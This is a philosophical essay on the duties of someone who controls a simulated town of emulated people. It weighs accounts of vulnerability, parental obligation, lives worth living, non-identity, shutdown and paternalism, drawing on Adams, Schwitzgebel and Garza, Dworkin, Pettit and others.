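Dependence needs a more exact definition. Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, distinguishes between absolute vulnerability, which is a substantial risk of a significant loss, and relational vulnerability, which involves someone else's power. He imagines people stuck at different depths in a pit that has occasional mudslides. Those at the bottom are in the most danger, but only because of the pit and the mud. Now suppose that someone higher up has a rope and could easily throw it down. Whether the person below gets out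 of danger now depends on whether the one above is willing to throw it. On Vrousalis's account, one person is relationally vulnerable to another if:

1. she lacks something that she needs in order to flourish;
2. she can get it only from the other person; and
3. the other person is free to withhold it.

He offers these conditions as sufficient, so there may be other ways of being vulnerable to someone. He gives incurable disease as an example of a vulnerability that doesn't depend on anyone else's power. In the town it would depend on the controller's power, because she can cure diseases that no doctor there can. The same goes for volcanoes. She could prevent almost everything that looks like bad luck from inside the simulation, so the people there depend on her power even when they think no one could help them.

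Vrousalis also notes that flourishing can require more than a decent minimum. The duty therefore extends to the 950, at least for goods only the controller can supply. A higher default mood might be one of these, if it would help them flourish. Better harvests are a less clear case, since the farmers might breed better wheat without her.

None of this gives the controller a duty to help. Vrousalis is mainly interested in exploitation, which he defines as using another's vulnerability to extract a net benefit, and a controller who forgets about the town for a year extracts nothing. Robert Goodin, whose account of vulnerability is similar, argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* that our special duties to family, friends and clients all arise because these people are especially vulnerable to what we do. If he is right, the controller has a special duty to the townspeople whether or not she made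 them.

An objection is that this makes special duties too common. The drowning child meets all three of Vrousalis's conditions while the passer-by is the only person near the pond, yet nobody thinks the passer-by has become the child's parent. The difference seems to be how long the dependence lasts and how much of life it covers. The passer-by can hand over the child and go home, whereas the townspeople need the controller even to breathe, and she remains the only person with access.

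### The locked-out maker, the heir and the accident

These grounds are easier to judge in cases where some of them are missing. Suppose a woman built the town and ran it for years, until a thief took over the machine and changed the password. In a second case, a woman inherits the machine and finds the town running on it. In a third, a technician restores a backup to test a new server, without knowing that it contains people, and starts a second town.

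| Case | Caused them to exist | Undertook their care | They depend on this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-out maker | Yes | Yes, in the past | No |
| Heir | No | Only if she accepts | Yes |
| Technician | Yes, by accident | No | Yes |

The locked-out maker can't end the pain, so she does no wrong by failing to end it, but she still seems to owe the townspeople something. She ought to tell the thief which setting causes the pain, and try to get the machine back if he is cruel. Her next-door neighbour, who has never had anything to do with the town, has much less reason to do these things. The philosopher David Archard distinguishes the obligation to make sure that someone brings up a child, which falls on those who caused it to exist, from the responsibilities of whoever actually brings it up. Similarly, a maker who loses control no longer has to provide the daily care, but she should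 still be concerned about who does.

The heir did not cause the situation. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that burdens similar to a maker's arise for someone who adopts an artificial being from a previous caretaker, which covers her if she accepts the inheritance. If she doesn't want it, she is like someone who finds a baby on her doorstep, who may refuse to raise the baby but can't just leave it there. Likewise, the heir has to keep the machine running while she looks for somebody competent to take over, and since ending the pain takes one keystroke, she ought to do that too. The woman with the baby can call an ambulance, but if nobody will take the town, the heir is stuck with a large responsibility that she did nothing to bring on herself. That is unfair to her, but shutting the machine down would shift the unfairness onto a thousand people who did even less to bring it about.

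The technician has doubled the number of townspeople to 2,000 and the number in chronic pain to 100. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument begins with people who *intentionally* make such a being, so it doesn't straightforwardly apply to him. But Bostrom and Shulman, who don't mention intention, say that creators have to consider the welfare of the minds they create. They count as creators both the original developer and "whoever may cause a particular instance to come into existence". Ordinary opinion about unplanned children mostly supports them, since few people think that a father owes his child nothing because the contraception failed. However, the father knew that sex can lead to children, while the technician thought he was just copying a file.

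Even if the technician has no special duty as a maker, he mustn't simply delete the new town, because he is the one at the keyboard when the mistake is discovered. But it would be fairer for his employer or the original developer to bear most of the long-term costs. Bostrom and Shulman say that society in general also has an obligation to consider the welfare of such minds.

Dependence best explains who has to act now, while causation helps explain who should pay and who can't walk away. An undertaking matters most when several people could take charge but only one has agreed to. The town's controller is the only person with access, so she has a duty of care even if she didn't build it. If she did build it, she has even less excuse for neglecting the people inside. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) treats the vulnerability of emulated minds as more a matter of institutional design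 than of individual ethics, but institutions also need some idea of what to demand from whoever is in charge.

### How much do parents owe?

The most demanding standard in the debate about having children is Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, proposed in 2001. It holds that people choosing among possible children should select the one whose life they expect, based on the available information, to go best or at least as well as any of the others. He had in mind couples using IVF, who might have a handful of embryos and some genetic information about each.

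Under the principle, a controller who hasn't started the town yet should choose the settings she expects to produce the best lives. But unlike a couple choosing among five embryos, she could keep revising her design forever. If she can always raise the default mood by another point, there is no best setting to choose. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject as simplistic the idea that a designer should always aim for the best-looking, cleverest, most virtuous and most capable beings by today's standards, and they warn that similar questions about disability and eugenics are notoriously hazardous.

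Procreative beneficence doesn't apply once the town is running, because it is a principle for selecting who will exist. It can require the controller to start with a happier population, but it doesn't require her to do anything for the population she already has. Savulescu has argued separately that parents' reasons to treat disease in their children are also reasons to enhance them. That argument would apply to the 950, but it needs its own defence, because most people think parents are allowed to do much less than the best for their children.

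The usual name for the lower standard comes from Donald Winnicott, a British paediatrician and psychoanalyst. His "good-enough mother" adapts almost completely to her newborn's needs, then less and less as the baby learns to cope. People now use the phrase more loosely for parents who meet their children's needs and give them a decent start without trying to perfect them. Bostrom and Shulman seem to want something like this when they say regulation should prevent the creation of digital minds that wouldn't have "adequately good lives". They also say that minds able to evaluate their own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they add that we should try not to create a miserable mind even if it would approve, since a designer could engineer the approval.

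How this applies to the town depends on what level counts as good enough. If the level is 1 or 2, ending the pain brings all 1,000 people up to it, and no other single change does so for more than 950. If the level is 4, ending the pain leaves everyone below it, while better harvests or higher moods would bring 950 people up to it and leave the other 50 below zero.

But a good parent wouldn't decide by counting how many of her children pass a threshold. If she had twenty children and one was in chronic pain, the same proportion as in the town, she wouldn't leave that child in pain to make the other nineteen a bit more cheerful, because she owes something to each child separately. A special duty of this kind can therefore justify putting the 50 first without the very heavy weighting of misery needed to get the same result from a total. It is less clear that she should think this way if she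 had a million children and one was ill.

Good-enough care may not be enough from a controller who could do better without any sacrifice. Parents can plead tiredness or the needs of their other children, but the controller can't. Winnicott, though, had a different reason for stopping at good enough. He thought that when mothers gradually stop anticipating every need, their babies benefit by learning to deal with a world that doesn't always do what they want. This reason still applies when helping is effortless, and it might justify leaving the farmers to sort out their own harvests. It doesn't justify chronic pain. It also gives no obvious support to a low default mood, which nobody in the town could learn to fix.

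We can test this with the concert ticket. It seemed too strong to say that the woman wronged the student next door by throwing her spare ticket away. But if the student were her son, he could reasonably feel that she had let him down. So a special relationship might turn some merely mean omissions into wrongs, which would help the 950. I wouldn't put too much weight on the example, though, because part of what hurts the son is the sign that his mother doesn't love him, and the townspeople may never have had a reason to think that the controller loved them.

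Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, takes the parental analogy from Schwitzgebel and Garza and argues that good parents want their children to be able to live good lives, not merely to be useful or compliant. They also care what sort of world and future their children will have. His argument applies only if the analogy holds, so it adds little support for the analogy, but it changes what the duty is about. A controller who cured the pain but let the electricity contract lapse a few days later would have failed as a parent, even if everyone was happy in between. Being *able* to live a good life, like having a fair shot at one, is an opportunity, and the 950 may already have it at 3.

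### Adults who can never leave home

One objection is that the townspeople are not children. Many have jobs and children of their own, and a parent owes a healthy forty-year-old very little. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that the parent model fits less well if an artificial being is capable of mature judgement from the start. An emulation of an adult would have that capacity because it would begin with a lifetime of memories.

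The objection conflates a parent's duty to provide with a parent's authority to decide. Parents can stop providing for grown children mainly because grown children can get what they need elsewhere. In Vrousalis's terms, the second condition no longer holds. That condition always holds for the 50, who depend on the controller for relief as much at forty as they did at four. But parents may overrule a small child who refuses medicine, because the child can't yet judge such things, whereas the townspeople can judge them. So the controller's duty to provide can last for their whole lives without giving her a parent's right to overrule them.

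*The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) suggests that the creators of artificial life may have obligations like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet. The pet comparison fits the town better in one respect, because pets stay dependent as adults. But owners decide what their pets eat and whether they breed, and treating the townspeople that way would insult people who can reason and object. A closer match might be someone who cares for an adult with a severe physical disability. The carer has to help with a great deal every day, but has no right to choose the other person's friends or politics.

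Parents also shape their children's values, and makers could do this far more thoroughly. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* suggests that training an AI system may be like educating a child, and adds that training is part of how such a system comes to exist, so it isn't simply altering someone who already exists. That might excuse a good deal of shaping before the town starts, but it can't excuse rewriting the desires of people who have lived there for years. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want limits even at the design stage. They say that created minds need freedom to explore values other than those their makers might impose, and they particularly dislike the idea of creating a being with a cheerful desire to sacrifice itself for its makers.

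A sense of parental duty could lead a controller to interfere too much. *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences* points out that parents are more tempted to intervene when a child leaves the path they had chosen for it, and that people who make artificial minds nearly always make them for some purpose. A controller who designed a quiet farming town might see a young woman's wish to give up farming and write poetry as a fault in the program, and correct it in the sincere belief that this was caring for her.

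## The view that a life worth living is enough

A controller who doesn't think of herself as a parent might say that the townspeople already have everything she owes them. Most of them are glad to be alive, and they wouldn't be alive without her machine. Her argument could go like this:

1. A person has a complaint against someone who makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been, breaks a promise to her or violates some other right of hers.
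2. Without the controller the townspeople would never have existed, and a life worth living is no worse than never existing.
3. The controller promised them nothing more, and nobody has a right to be as happy as possible.
4. So people whose lives are worth living have no complaint against her.

We often think this way about gifts. A man who gives his niece £1,000 doesn't wrong her by not giving her £2,000, even if he could afford it. The second step is the doubtful one, because it relies on comparing a townswoman's life with no life at all. When she asks for help, she is comparing her life with the one she would have if the controller helped her.

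### The simulator's defence

*Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, a post by the blogger Philosophy Bear, has a simulator make a version of this argument to a subject who accuses her of treating him badly. She asks whether he would prefer never to have existed. He says no, but that she could have made things much better. She answers that she is running the simulation to find something out, and that perpetual bliss would interfere with it. She gets her data and he gets a life worth living, so she asks how she has wronged him.

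When he says that she could easily improve things, she replies that her computing budget is limited and that she would lose her funding if she spent it on blissful lives, so his real alternatives were this life or none. Philosophy Bear concludes only that her conduct is defensible on at least one coherent view of what is good, so we can't be sure that our own simulators, if we have any, are malign.

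The town's controller can't give the same answer, because she could end the pain with little effort or loss. Whether a research purpose could excuse her is a separate question.

The simulator also hedges about whose lives have to be worth living. She says she has made sure that each life is, or at least that the species as a whole experiences more good than bad. The town already passes the second test, because 950 people at 3 and 50 at −4 add up to 2,650, but the happiness of his neighbours doesn't help a man with chronic pain.

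The first test depends on the period it covers. Suppose a woman's wellbeing was 3 until she was forty and then fell to −4. If we can add up the years, thirty years of pain would cancel the good ones. A controller who owed her only a life worth living on the whole could leave her in pain for 29 years. Philosophy Bear suggests that a simulator might also give an afterlife to people whose earthly lives were worse than not existing. The simulator could then put off helping them until after they died.

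### Adams on creating less than the best

Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, gives a more careful version of the argument. He concludes that Judaeo-Christian ethics doesn't require a perfectly good God to create the best possible world. He sets utilitarianism aside, since a utilitarian God plainly would have to create it.

Adams first argues that if God created a world less good than the best one, this would not wrong the people who would have lived in the best world. They never exist, and nobody can wrong or be unkind to someone who never exists. This undercuts one practical argument for low standards, that high ones would discourage controllers from creating decent lives. If high standards lead a controller to create nobody, then on Adams's view she wrongs nobody.

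That leaves the people God does create. Adams describes a world with three features:

1. None of its inhabitants would have existed in the best possible world.
2. None of them has a life so miserable that it would have been better for them never to have existed.
3. All of them are at least as happy as they would have been in any other possible world in which they could have existed.

God wrongs nobody by creating this world, because no other choice would have been better for anyone in it.

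The town lacks the third feature, since the controller could make everyone in it happier right away. Adams considers a world that also lacks it, and rejects two complaints an inhabitant might make. One is that God should have given the inhabitant better circumstances even at some other creature's expense, which Adams regards as a demand for special treatment. The other is that God should never create a world containing anyone who would have been happier in a different world. Adams supposes for the sake of argument that only the best world would satisfy this principle. A God who followed it would therefore have created the best world, which wouldn't include the person complaining.

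A woman in the town can make a different complaint, that the controller should help her now, at nobody else's expense. Neither of Adams's replies addresses this complaint, because she isn't asking for special treatment and would still exist if the controller helped her.

Adams treats kindness as a further question. He concedes that if being kind to someone means tending to promote her happiness, God is less than perfectly kind to anyone he could have made happier. But he thinks a perfectly good agent may be less than perfectly kind for weighty enough reasons, such as protecting someone else's freedom, or wanting to create and love a whole group of people who can't all be as happy as possible. A controller who leaves the 950 at 3 because she can't be bothered has no such reason.

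Adams also has to explain why creating less than the best wouldn't reveal a flaw in God's character. Plato thought it would be a sign of envy. Adams appeals to grace, a disposition to love people whether or not they merit it. Jerome Weinstock objected in 1975 that God would have been just as gracious in giving undeserved life to superior beings. Adams can accept this, because he claims only that a gracious creator needn't choose the most excellent creatures. But grace is a poor excuse for neglecting the creatures one has chosen, because someone who loves ordinary people as they are will normally want to relieve their pain.

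### People who would not otherwise have existed

Adams's argument relies on the non-identity problem, and he tests it on the case of a couple who badly want to raise a child with a severe intellectual disability. Before conceiving, they take a drug that they know will cause one. They have plenty of money, they devote themselves to the child, and the child is happy on the whole. Adams agrees that the couple do something wrong, but he denies that they wrong the child, because the child's life isn't worse than never existing, and without the drug they would have had a different child.

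Adams rejects the explanation that the parents did wrong because we mustn't knowingly create a less excellent being than we could. He thinks a man may breed goldfish even though he could have bred dogs, and parents may turn down a drug that would give them a child of superhuman intelligence with better prospects of happiness. His own explanation is that parents ought to respect God's purposes for human life.

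Adams (1979), in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*, gives an example with a less religious answer. Suppose we leave no oil or coal for the people of 2140. Our energy policy affects where people live and whom they marry, so after a few decades almost everyone born will be someone who would not have existed under a different policy. If the people of 2140 have lives worth living, they can't say that we made them worse off. Adams still thinks we ought to conserve fuel, mainly because we should care what kind of society we are creating. A controller who carelessly starts a gloomy town may be open to the same criticism, even if nobody in the town has a personal complaint.

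How far non-identity answers the townspeople's own complaints depends on what she is deciding.

| The controller's decision | Would the people affected have existed otherwise? | Does non-identity answer their complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the town with settings that give some people bad backs | No, different settings would have produced different people | Yes, if their lives are worth living |
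| Starts an emulation of a particular woman in a bleak town instead of a pleasant one | Yes, the same scan could run in either | No |
| Refuses to improve the harvests | The present 1,000 would, but most people born decades later wouldn't | Only for those born later |
| Refuses to end the pain of the 50 | Yes | No |

The emulation differs from an ordinary birth in what fixes a person's identity. Adams thinks our beginnings make us who we are, and he mentions the suggestion that nobody from a different egg and sperm could have been him. An emulation begins with a scan, which the controller can load into any surroundings she likes. It seems natural to call the result the same person in either town, so she has less of an excuse based on non-identity, even at the start.

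Adams does have an argument that applies to people who already exist. He argues that if God had always prevented evils like ours, history would have gone differently and we wouldn't be here. We have benefited from God's policy of permitting them, so it isn't unfair to us if God continues it. The controller could similarly say that if she had always cured chronic pain, different couples would have married and the 50 would never have existed.

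But Adams limits this argument to evils that are necessary for some good end, and the benefit that the sufferers received has to be an instance of that end. He says that if a policy happened to keep you off a flight that crashed, that doesn't show that continuing the policy is fair to you. Any effect of chronic pain on the town's marriages looks like an accident of this kind, because the controller doesn't need to keep anyone in pain if she wants the townspeople to go on having children.

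Adams's other argument is about evils that shape a life. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later became famous and, it seems, happy. Adams doubts that, as an adult, she had good reason to wish she had kept them. Even if a life with sight and hearing had been happier, it would have contained almost none of the projects and friendships she cared about.

In the same way, a townsman who has lived with pain for twenty years might refuse to have those years rewound and run again without it, because he would lose the marriage and the work he has now. He could still want the pain to stop tonight, which would take neither from him. Adams himself says that what is preferable *before* an action generally matters most in judging whoever performs it.

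### A perfect being that need not help

In *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, Murphy restates a more radical argument from his book *God's Own Ethics* (2017). He holds that an absolutely perfect being may promote its creatures' wellbeing but doesn't have to, and needs no reason not to. Since the argument doesn't depend on who would otherwise have existed, it would also permit a refusal to help existing people.

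Murphy reviews the usual explanations of why other people's good gives us reasons to act. Hobbesians say we are vulnerable to one another and need to cooperate, and Humeans say we feel sympathy. Aristotelians say concern for others is part of being a good member of our kind. Kantians say each of us is one person among others who are equally real, so we can't consistently care about our own pain and ignore theirs. Murphy argues that none of these explanations applies to a perfect being, which is radically different from us and needs nothing from us.

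Murphy then distinguishes two kinds of reason, as Duncan explains in a review of *God's Own Ethics*. A requiring reason makes it irrational not to act, other things being equal, while a justifying reason makes acting rational but optional. Murphy thinks that creatures' wellbeing gives a perfect being only justifying reasons, because sovereignty is one of its perfections and more discretion gives it greater sovereignty. He adds that the being doesn't pass up any value by leaving creatures as they are, since it already contains all the value there is and they are good only by sharing in it. However, it must never intend evil.

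Duncan isn't persuaded. He imagines finding a magic button labelled "Malaria Be Gone", which only he can press and which has no bad side effects. He argues that if he left it alone because he didn't want to concern himself with malaria even for a moment, he would be ignoring a very strong reason to press it. He also finds it implausible that a holy being couldn't intend evil but could be indifferent to it.

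The town's controller is much more like Duncan at the button than like Murphy's perfect being. Murphy says he wants to leave human ethics as it is, and that all humans should care about every human's suffering, so his view doesn't excuse a human controller. An alien controller might feel no sympathy and need nothing from the town, but she would still be one finite agent among others and wouldn't contain all the value in the universe.

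If Murphy's argument did apply to controllers, it would also undermine the standard of a life worth living. He thinks creatures would have no valid complaint against a perfect being even if their lives weren't worth living, just as they would have none against an unfortunate natural world. A controller would then be free to leave the 50 at −4 permanently.

### If there is no highest level

The controller might protest that whatever level she chose, someone could ask for more. *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Brown and Nagasawa 2005) defends God in roughly this way. Any world full of happy creatures can be improved by adding a few more, and perhaps by making the existing ones happier. If there is no best world, God can't be at fault for failing to create it.

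They illustrate the point with a strange car that is speeding towards someone who can't move, and you can't steer. She is 50 metres away, and the car will stop in time only if the brakes come on while it is more than 20 metres from her. The brakes are less likely to fail the further the car has travelled, so braking at 21 metres is better than braking at 22, 20.5 is better still, and there is no best distance. It would be absurd to conclude that you shouldn't brake at all, or that braking at 21 metres is wrong.

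Brown and Nagasawa accept that some choices may still not be good enough. Braking at 50 metres, when the brakes are most likely to fail, is plausibly one of them. A critic of God could likewise say that our world isn't good enough, even if there is no best world.

The argument therefore rules out a duty to maximise, but the controller still has a duty not to stop too low. Leaving the 50 at −4 when she could end their pain would breach that duty, like never touching the brake. It is harder to say whether 3 is good enough for the 950, and Brown and Nagasawa expect any threshold to be vague. Her critics can't demand every easy improvement because, with no limit to how good the lives could be, she would never finish. They could ask her to make one substantial improvement when it takes her almost no effort, and let her decide how large it should be. She couldn't justify doing nothing by saying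 that she could always have done more.

In the town as described, the controller has only four changes to choose from, so any consistent ranking will put at least one at the top. Grover (1993), in *Satisfied pigs and dissatisfied philosophers*, argues against George Schlesinger that the desirability of a being's state can't increase without limit. If so, there may be a best level of wellbeing for each of the 1,000 people, although the controller could still add more. Rubio (2019), in *In Defense of No Best World*, argues that there is no best world overall, against recent defences of one by Klaas Kraay and Nevin Climenhaga.

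### Do people owe their makers for existing?

A bolder controller might say that the townspeople owe *her*, and that she may stop their lives whenever she likes as long as those lives have been good overall. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an owner saying this to a robot with a human-like mind. The robot cost $1,000 to build and costs $10 a month to maintain, and after a couple of years the owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner calls it an ingrate.

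The owner can compare the robot to a steer that lives happily until the rancher kills it for meat. The rancher would never have bred the steer otherwise, so it couldn't have had its good life without the early death. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure how well this argument works for animals, but they reject it for beings like us. They imagine a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son has eight happy years. On his ninth birthday, the couple decide that they would rather have a boat than go on paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They say they would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

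The boy had a life worth living, and eight good years were better for him than none. A defender of the view can reply that he had a right not to be killed, which the first step of the controller's argument allows for. But the defender then concedes that giving the boy life didn't cancel his rights against his parents, and needs some other reason to think that giving the townspeople life cancels any claim they have to the controller's help. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that the boy's debt for his existence, if he has one, is "not a callable debt".

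In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, a creator builds a Heaven, where AIs feel intense pleasure from playing harps, and a Hell, where he tortures them, and he moves them between the two. When one of the AIs, Job, complains on his way to Hell, the creator replies that Job's pleasures in Heaven make his life as a whole worth living. The creator might not have bothered to make Job if he couldn't torture him. Schwitzgebel rejects this defence and favours a duty more like a parent's.

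Most people will side with Job. His life may contain more good than bad, but the creator could stop the torture without taking away any of the pleasure. The same is true of the woman who had forty good years before her pain began, so those years don't justify the controller leaving her in pain.

The view is therefore best narrowed to the claim that a controller must give people lives worth living, must not kill or torture them, and must relieve severe pain, but owes them nothing more. She could still leave the 950 at 3. However, this version can't rest on the comparison with never existing, because Job and the nine-year-old are both better off than if they had never existed. It has to rest on the distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them, which is harder to draw when the controller's machine produces their moods.

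### Switching off the town

Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) treats the ending of simulations as a problem for advanced civilisations in general. They can answer most questions about the future with equations for how groups behave, but sometimes they have to simulate individuals in enough detail that those individuals hope, suffer and love. Most people in the novel think that these individuals have as much right to live as anyone else, and that switching them off at the end of a run is therefore genocide.

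A small minority of civilisations create simulated people and later end the simulation, sometimes apparently for fun. Others reason that nobody suffers if the end is instant and comes without warning, and that the people in the simulation only return to not existing. Most civilisations either avoid creating such people or commit from the start to running the simulation indefinitely.

The case for a painless shutdown depends on whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus thought it didn't. Philosophy Bear expects most people to disagree with him after careful thought, and suggests that if our simulators are benign and regard death as a harm, we might expect them to provide an afterlife. A common objection to Epicurus is that death deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had. On that account, a painless shutdown still takes a great deal from the 950. Mercy to the 50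 doesn't require shutting down the town, because the controller can end their pain without ending their lives.

Pausing the town doesn't harm its people in this way if she restarts it, but a permanent pause deprives them of as much as a shutdown would. If she can't keep the town running, she should at least save its state, which would presumably cost far less and let someone else restart it.

Running the town forever could be very expensive, and a controller who can't afford a long commitment has a good reason not to start. If she has already started and money runs short, she has options that parents don't. She could run the town at a tenth of its speed, which might cut her monthly bill by about nine-tenths without anyone inside noticing. Ana and Vijay should have gone without the boat even though they had no such way to reduce the cost of raising their son.

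## The view that people's self-rule limits what a controller may do for them

The first three views disagree about how much a controller must do for the townspeople, but none of them gives the townspeople much say in it. Suppose the controller believes that poets are usually miserable and quietly removes the young farmer's wish to write poetry. If she then lived more happily on the farm, a total utilitarian would count that as a gain. People who put autonomy first think the controller has wronged her anyway, because the choice was hers.

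People who hold this view usually cite John Stuart Mill. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin starts from Mill's principle that interfering with an adult's liberty is justified only by "self-protection", meaning the protection of other people. The adult's own good isn't a sufficient reason. Dworkin finds two kinds of argument for this in Mill, one utilitarian and one that gives free choice an absolute value.

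Arneson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also called *Paternalism*, describes the utilitarian argument that allowing paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. On this view, governments blunder because they know so little about the people they are trying to help. The argument is much weaker against a controller who can read everyone's mind, even if she can't foresee how the poetry will turn out. Dworkin thinks it creates only a presumption against interfering, and for a controller even that presumption may be weak.

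The argument from free choice applies whether or not a person in the simulation makes mistakes. Mill wrote that a man's way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. If he was right, the person loses something when the controller decides for them, even if the controller decides well.

### When help is paternalistic

Dworkin sets out three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by omitting to do it, if:

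1. this interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. she does it without the other's consent; and
3. she does it only because she believes it will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote his interests, values or good.

People don't consent to what they don't know about, so a controller who works in secret always meets the second condition, lack of consent. A kind one will usually meet the third too, because she acts for the person's good. Whether her help is paternalistic therefore depends mostly on the first condition, interference with the person's liberty or autonomy, which Dworkin finds the hardest to pin down. Threats and lies clearly interfere. Dworkin is less sure about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who might kill himself. He also describes a father who doesn't trust one of his children with money and leaves it to another child, to spend in the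 first one's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no interference with that child's liberty. A controller who secretly sends rain to a dry field seems to interfere even less than this father does.

Paternalists disagree about whether they may override a choice that someone makes freely and with full knowledge. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

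Soft paternalism allows a controller to use force in fewer cases than a bystander. She can read the man's mind to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, so she doesn't have to grab him first. If he doesn't know, she can put up a sign in Japanese or mend the bridge overnight. She might still have to hold him back if he is too depressed to be choosing voluntarily. Dworkin suggests that because we all know we can become depressed, we would agree to at least short-term interference to find out whether a suicidal person is ill and to try to treat him.

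Hard paternalism is more alarming in a controller than in a government. A government that bans cigarettes has to catch people smoking them, and the smokers can complain about the law and vote against it. A controller can permanently remove everyone's desire to smoke, which would leave no smokers to object.

Paternalists also differ in what they think people are wrong about. A weak paternalist corrects only people's choice of means. She may force a motorist to wear a seat belt if he cares more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist also overrides people's ends, and makes a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he cares more about the wind in his hair than about safety. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* draws a similar distinction about the standard the paternalist uses. An internal paternalist holds that a person is mistaken by the standards of her own outlook, including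 those of her "true" or "ideal" self, while an external paternalist judges her by standards from outside it. The young farmer may be wrong that she'll be able to live on her poems, and she would want to know that. A controller who simply thinks that farming is a better life than writing is applying her own standard, not the farmer's.

### What the four changes do to people's judgment

| Change | Effect on people's judgment | Effect on their options |
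|---|---|---|
| End the pain | Leaves it alone, except that pain no longer distracts them | Widens them for the 50 |
| Improve the harvests | Leaves it alone | Widens them for everyone |
| Raise moods | Bypasses it | Might widen them for people whose low spirits hold them back |
| Rewrite desires | Replaces part of what they judge with | Leaves them the same but makes people want fewer of them |

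Ending the pain bypasses people's judgment in the same way an aspirin does, by changing what goes on in their heads without giving them a reason for anything. Bypassing someone's reason matters most when what changes ought to respond to reasons. A woman doesn't have reasons for her toothache, as she can for believing her neighbour or wanting to leave town. Curing the 50 also lets them do things the pain had made impossible, such as working a full day or walking to the next village. The cure would meet Dworkin's first condition only for someone who had decided to refuse treatment.

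If a controller improves harvests, nobody in the simulation can opt out, but a farmer can still sell the extra grain, give it away or leave it in the field. Someone who has staked his savings on a drought-resistant crop may lose them. But his neighbours could also have ruined him by growing more wheat, and few people would say that they had interfered with his autonomy.

Moods are in between, because they partly respond to reasons. A widow grieves because her husband died, and a woman's unhappiness in her marriage may finally make her leave it. If the controller raises the unhappy wife's mood by 2, she may stay even though she hasn't changed her mind about her husband.

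A comparison with "nudges" shows how little say the townspeople would have in what the controller does to their moods. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, without forbidding any option, so that they are more likely to choose well. One employer hung a picture of eyes above the office coffee pot, and more workers paid for their coffee. Most workers asked about the picture hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with paying. Dworkin says a hidden nudge plausibly limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it once she knew about it, and it would then stop working. The office workers could ignore the eyes once they knew about the nudge, but the townspeople would go on feeling cheerful even if they found out what the controller had done.

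She could respect their judgment better by putting a dial in every house that lets people raise their own moods. The unhappy wife could then leave her dial alone until she had decided about her marriage.

Rewriting desires is hardest to reconcile with self-rule, though it isn't always wrong. An addict may hate her craving and beg someone to remove it, and a controller who did so would be helping her live by her own values. But the change proposed for the town would remove every wish for something people don't have, including wishes they are proud of. The townspeople would presumably approve afterwards, but their approval would come from values the controller had given them.

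Something similar happens to Emma, the emulation that Bradley and Saad imagine. When she begins to believe that humans would be wrong to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief and gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. Bradley and Saad call the deletions brainwashing and argue that pleasure wouldn't make up for wrongs like this. They quote Schwitzgebel's point that someone who steals $1,000 from a colleague can't justify it by saying that he once supported her pay rise. The comparison fits the town less well, because there the edit that overrides people's values also makes them happier, and the controller makes it for their sake. The controller's motive is better than the company's, but the young woman still loses her wish to write just as completely.

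### The kind controller

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. He holds that one person dominates another if she can interfere in his choices at will and nothing makes her take his interests into account, even if she never interferes. By this definition, a controller would not make the townspeople free just by never touching their minds.

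Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master lets him go where he likes and marry whom he likes, so the slave is free on an ordinary view of freedom as being left alone. But he can do these things only because the master happens to be in a good mood, and he has no protection if that mood changes. He will therefore be tempted to flatter the master and to watch what he says.

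The townspeople are in much the same position, except that they may not know it. If they have never heard of the controller, they avoid some of the usual effects of living under a master, such as feeling they must flatter her, but she has just as much power over them. Pettit's view also implies that they would be no freer under a controller who never intervened than under one who cured every disease, since either could do whatever she liked at any time.

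This makes domination an awkward argument for leaving people alone. A controller can't end it by doing nothing. She could destroy her own access and let the program run, but then nobody could help the 50 in pain. The more natural remedy is to give the townspeople a check on her power, such as a vote or a right to complain to somebody who can overrule her. Bradley and Saad similarly include disenfranchisement among the wrongs done to Emma. She lives under other people's rules and can't influence them, although she can reason about politics as well as an ordinary adult.

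A check on the controller would change what her help means to the people she helps, as well as how safe it is. If she cures the 50 as a favour, they have one more reason to keep her happy, whereas if they can demand the cure and get it, they owe her no gratitude or good behaviour in return. Pettit's argument therefore doesn't excuse the controller from helping, but it does imply that her benevolence is a poor substitute for rights.

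### Minds that can disagree with their makers

A controller may also decide what sort of people there will be, so some of the worst threats to self-rule arise before anyone has made a choice. Schwitzgebel and Garza give the example of a cow in a futuristic restaurant whose whole aim in life is to become dinner. It offers itself to the diners as the dish of the day and takes offence when one of them orders a salad. Another of their examples is Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile.

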